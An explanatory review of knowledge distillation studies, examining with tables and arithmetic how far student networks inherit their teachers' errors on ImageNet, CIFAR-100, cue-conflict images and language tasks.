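| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement rate | Teacher's errors repeated (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 42% |
| Three ResNet-50s | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% | 52% |
| Five ResNet-50s | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 55% |

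The last column follows from the other three. The single teacher and its student can both be right on at most 74.8% of the images, but they agree on 85.5%. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 10.7% of the images, which is 42% of the images the teacher got wrong.

Unrelated networks share errors too, so these figures don't show that the students learned the errors from their teachers. Stanton and colleagues used a stricter control than a student trained on labels: another student, distilled in the same way from a different teacher. On CIFAR-100, this student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. Most of the agreement evidently depended little on which teacher the student had.

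### Why imitation falls short

A student might disagree with its teacher because the transfer data leave too much undetermined, as in the two-cue example. Stanton and colleagues tested this by training teachers on one half of CIFAR-100 and distilling them on either half or on both. Students distilled only on the half the teacher hadn't seen agreed with it more than students distilled only on the teacher's own training images, but they were less accurate. The highest agreement was only about 85%. Adding random noise or unrelated pictures to the transfer data reduced both agreement and accuracy.

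Stanton and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 to 4 helped more than most changes to the data. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* instead reports that higher temperatures reduce transfer. The loss functions may explain the conflict. Stanton and colleagues multiply the distillation term by T², but the later study's formula has no such factor. If its code follows the formula, raising the temperature also weakened the distillation term.

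The larger obstacle was optimisation, as students failed to match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. Agreement on these images was 95% when they included 50,000 generated pictures, and it fell to 60% with heavy augmentation. In a simplified test with two ResNet-20s, training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images from 79.0% to only 83.3%.

Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture or less, the student settled on a different solution. At 37.5% or more, it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. Starting the student from the teacher's own untrained initial weights made no difference. Ordinary distillation therefore seems to produce a student that approximates the teacher but makes some errors of its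 own.

In these experiments, closer agreement sometimes came with lower accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* reports the reverse when the student has much less data than its teacher. Distillation raised accuracy by 25.5 percentage points, from 35.4%, when the student trained on a tenth of CIFAR-100, and by 2.1 points when it trained on the full dataset. But a gain as large as 25.5 points would raise the student's agreement with any accurate teacher.

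### When the teacher is wrong

Agreement between teacher and student is more informative when measured separately on the images the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* does this on Tiny ImageNet, with ten students per setting. The teacher and students are all ResNet-50s with the same starting weights. In one control, students learned from labels alone. In the other, they trained with the usual distillation loss, but the soft labels gave every class the same probability and so contained nothing from the teacher.

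With ordinary teachers, distillation hardly changed the student's agreement. These teachers had fitted their training images almost perfectly, so at temperature 1 their soft labels were nearly identical to the true labels. A second group of teachers had trained on randomly distorted images. They classified only 84% of their training images correctly, although they did better on test images than the first group (64% against 61%). The table shows the students of one of these teachers:

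| Distillation weight | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (labels alone) | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 0.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| 0.5 | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| 0.9 | 86.4% | 64.2% |

Agreement rose by 6 points while accuracy hardly changed, so a general improvement can't explain the rise. At the highest weight, agreement rose over the better control by about 12 points on the images the teacher got wrong, but by only about 3 points on those it got right.

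The study describes this imbalance as a bias towards passing on errors, but some of it was unavoidable. A student trained on labels usually already gives the same answer as the teacher when the teacher is right. Agreement can rise much more when the teacher is wrong, because there are 198 other wrong answers to choose from.

The 12-point rise is still some of the best evidence that students learn their teachers' mistakes. It would be stronger with the control that Stanton and colleagues used, a student of another teacher trained on distorted images. Without that control, some of the rise could come from errors common to all networks trained on such images. The students also didn't gain much accuracy from their teachers. The most accurate student in the experiment, at 65.7%, had learned from the uniform soft labels.

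The teacher trained on Stylized-ImageNet probably passed on many errors too, since its closest student became almost as inaccurate. But Ojha and colleagues do not report how often the two networks agreed, so the number of errors the networks shared is unknown.

### Agreement on cue-conflict images

Ojha and colleagues did measure agreement for two other pairs of networks. One was a VGG-19 teaching a ResNet-18, and the other was Swin-Base teaching Swin-Tiny, two sizes of the same kind of transformer. Distillation used only ordinary ImageNet photographs. The figures are averages of two students:

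| Student | VGG-19 and ResNet-18, cue-conflict images | VGG-19 and ResNet-18, ImageNet | Swin pair, cue-conflict images | Swin pair, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22.8% | 75.6% | 37.3% | 88.8% |
| Output distillation | 29.3% | 77.2% | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Feature distillation | 27.7% | 76.5% | 38.5% | 89.0% |
| Contrastive distillation | 30.9% | 78.4% | 39.2% | 89.0% |

Agreement rose by up to 8 points on the cue-conflict images and by less than 3 on ordinary photographs. Ojha and colleagues suggest that agreement rose more on the unfamiliar images because it had more room to rise, and the numbers support this explanation. For the ResNet-18, contrastive distillation removed about 11% of the disagreement on both kinds of image, and output distillation removed 8% on the cue-conflict images and 7% on the photographs.

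On ordinary photographs, we can also check how much of the rise comes from accuracy. Two networks agree when both are right or both give the same wrong answer. For a fixed teacher, it follows that

rise in agreement − rise in accuracy = rise in images both get wrong + rise in images with the same wrong answer

Contrastive distillation raised the ResNet-18's agreement with the teacher by 2.8 points and its accuracy by 0.4, so the remaining 2.4 points of agreement must come from shared errors of one kind or the other. For output distillation, the remainder is 1.0 point. These small amounts suggest that distillation made the students' errors slightly more like the teacher's, even on familiar images.

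The same check can't be done on the cue-conflict images without the students' shape accuracy. The agreement rates also differ from kappa as *Beyond accuracy* defines it. Kappa corrects for chance and counts any answer other than the shape as an error, whereas an agreement rate rises whenever two networks name the same texture.

Suppose the teacher answers by texture on 60% of the images and the student on 40%, with no connection between the two sets. Both will answer by texture on 24% of the images. If distillation makes the student better at recognising textures, so that it answers by texture on 50%, the overlap rises to 30%. This rise is about as large as the ResNet-18's, but the student's texture answers are still unconnected to its teacher's. If the student's shape answers stay the same, its kappa with the teacher does not change.

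VGG-19 probably has a strong texture bias, as VGG-16 does, so the teacher and student may give the same texture-based answers. The student may even have become more texture-biased. Ojha and colleagues report no shape bias scores for these students.

The rates also seem too low for the usual 16 categories. Two standard CNNs that each classified a little over half of the images by texture would agree on about 30% by chance. The researchers therefore probably compared top predictions among all 1,000 classes. In that case, a teacher's "Indian elephant" and a student's "African elephant" would count as a disagreement, although both predictions match the texture.

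Silhouettes have no surface texture, so a student and its teacher can't agree on them by both choosing the class that matches the texture. On silhouettes, the ResNet-18's agreement with its teacher rose from 12.8% to 31.3% with output distillation and 37.8% with contrastive distillation, but fell to 10.0% with feature distillation. The paper's text instead reports the large rise for line drawings, which also lack surface texture. Each set has only 160 images, and the students could have learned to default to the same few classes as the teacher when their confidence is low. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily show that students and teachers interpret shapes in the same way.

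No study appears to have reported the kappa between a teacher and its distilled student on cue-conflict images. Interpreting that kappa would require comparing it with the kappa for a student trained independently of the teacher, since two unrelated CNNs can reach about 0.6 on these images.

The closest available figures are for text rather than images. In *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations*, Aguilar, Ling and colleagues (2019) distilled BERT, a language model, into a version with half as many layers to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Kappa, calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers, was 0.58 for a student trained on soft labels alone and 0.76 for one that also imitated the teacher's attention patterns and internal features. These students repeated 64% and 78% of the teacher's errors, respectively. The paper gives no such counts for an independent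 student, so it is unknown what share of these errors was inherited. But both students had the same teacher and architecture, which suggests that closer imitation led to more shared errors.

### Errors specific to one teacher

Ojha and colleagues also tested whether distilled students become easier to fool with adversarial images in general or only with those designed to fool their own teacher. Images designed to fool the VGG-19 teacher fooled an independent VGG-11 student 62.3% of the time and distilled VGG-11 students between 69.7% and 79.8% of the time, depending on the distillation method. Images designed to fool an unrelated ResNet-18 fooled the independent student 69.0% of the time and the distilled students about 70.6% of the time. So distillation had not made the students much easier to fool in general.

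In another test, the researchers chose distilled ResNet-18s that were no more accurate than the independent one. Their ResNet-50 teacher's adversarial images still fooled them more often, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference either. However, an image counts as fooling a student if it changes the student's answer at all, so the new answer may differ from the teacher's.

A teacher can also affect how accurate its student is on different groups of images. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify faces by gender, leaving out one of seven racial groups. Its student learned from a different set of faces that included that group. Without the teacher, the student was about equally accurate on all groups. Distillation raised its overall accuracy, but by less for the group missing from the teacher's training data. The student thus inherited uneven accuracy across groups, although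 its errors on individual faces may have differed from the teacher's.

### A transformer taught by a CNN

Differences in architecture do not prevent a student from moving towards its teacher's answers. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, introduced DeiT and its distillation output. Their teacher was a RegNetY, a CNN with an error rate of 17.1% on ImageNet. They compared its answers with those of DeiT-B, their largest transformer:

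| DeiT-B | Error rate | Disagreement with the CNN | Disagreement with DeiT-B trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels alone | 18.2% | 13.3% | – |
| Distilled, class output | 17.0% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| Distilled, distillation output | 16.9% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

The distillation output disagreed with the teacher 3.3 percentage points less often than the undistilled transformer did. Its accuracy was 1.3 points higher, which can account for at most 1.3 points of that drop. The other 2.0 points come from an increase in shared errors. The table doesn't show whether the student mainly failed on more of the images the teacher got wrong or more often gave the same wrong answer.

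The distillation output was closer to the CNN than to a transformer trained on labels, while the class output was slightly closer to the transformer. The two outputs disagreed on only 5.0% of the images. Touvron and colleagues take the closeness to the CNN as a possible sign that the student inherited some of the teacher's convolutional bias. They did not test whether the student was equally close to a CNN that had not taught it, so it is unclear whether the student learned this teacher's own mistakes or something common to CNNs.

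### Departures that follow a pattern

The answers on which a student departs from its teacher are not random. Nagarajan and colleagues compared the two networks image by image, using the probability p that each gave to the teacher's top class. They converted it to a confidence score:

confidence = log(p / (1 − p))

In more than 20 experiments, students tended to exaggerate their teachers' scores rather than match them. They were less confident than their teachers on images the teachers were unsure about, and on most of the text tasks they were even more confident where the teachers were confident. The pattern persisted across changes in learning rate, batch size and training time, but it was weak or absent in a few cases.

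A student may drop some of its teacher's errors if it gives less probability to answers the teacher was unsure of. For example, a teacher shown a cat might give "fox" 40%, "cat" 35% and "dog" 25%. If the student lowers "fox" to 30% and gives the difference to "cat", it classifies the image correctly. Correcting a confident mistake, with "fox" at 90%, would take a much larger change. Since classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, students may disagree with their teachers most often on the images the teachers get wrong. This is compatible with the Tiny ImageNet result, because a distilled student can disagree with many of its teacher's errors and still repeat more of them than a student trained on labels.

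For language models, the direction of the KL divergence can determine whether an error passes to the student. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, a mistake their students almost never made at first. Each student then wrote its own lists and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every word or word fragment. With forward KL, the direction normally used for image classifiers, the students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 points within 42 training steps. With reverse KL, which swaps the roles of teacher and student in the formula, it rose by less than 0.05 points. The reverse-KL update for each choice is proportional to the probability the student already gives it, so the update toward a mistake the student almost never makes is tiny. If the teacher errs 20% of the time and the student 0.07%, this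 update is initially about 50 times smaller than with forward KL. But reverse KL could simply delay the error. In one setting, three of eight students acquired it when training lasted five times as long, and students that already made the mistake in as few as 0.11% of their outputs could acquire it within the original 42 steps.
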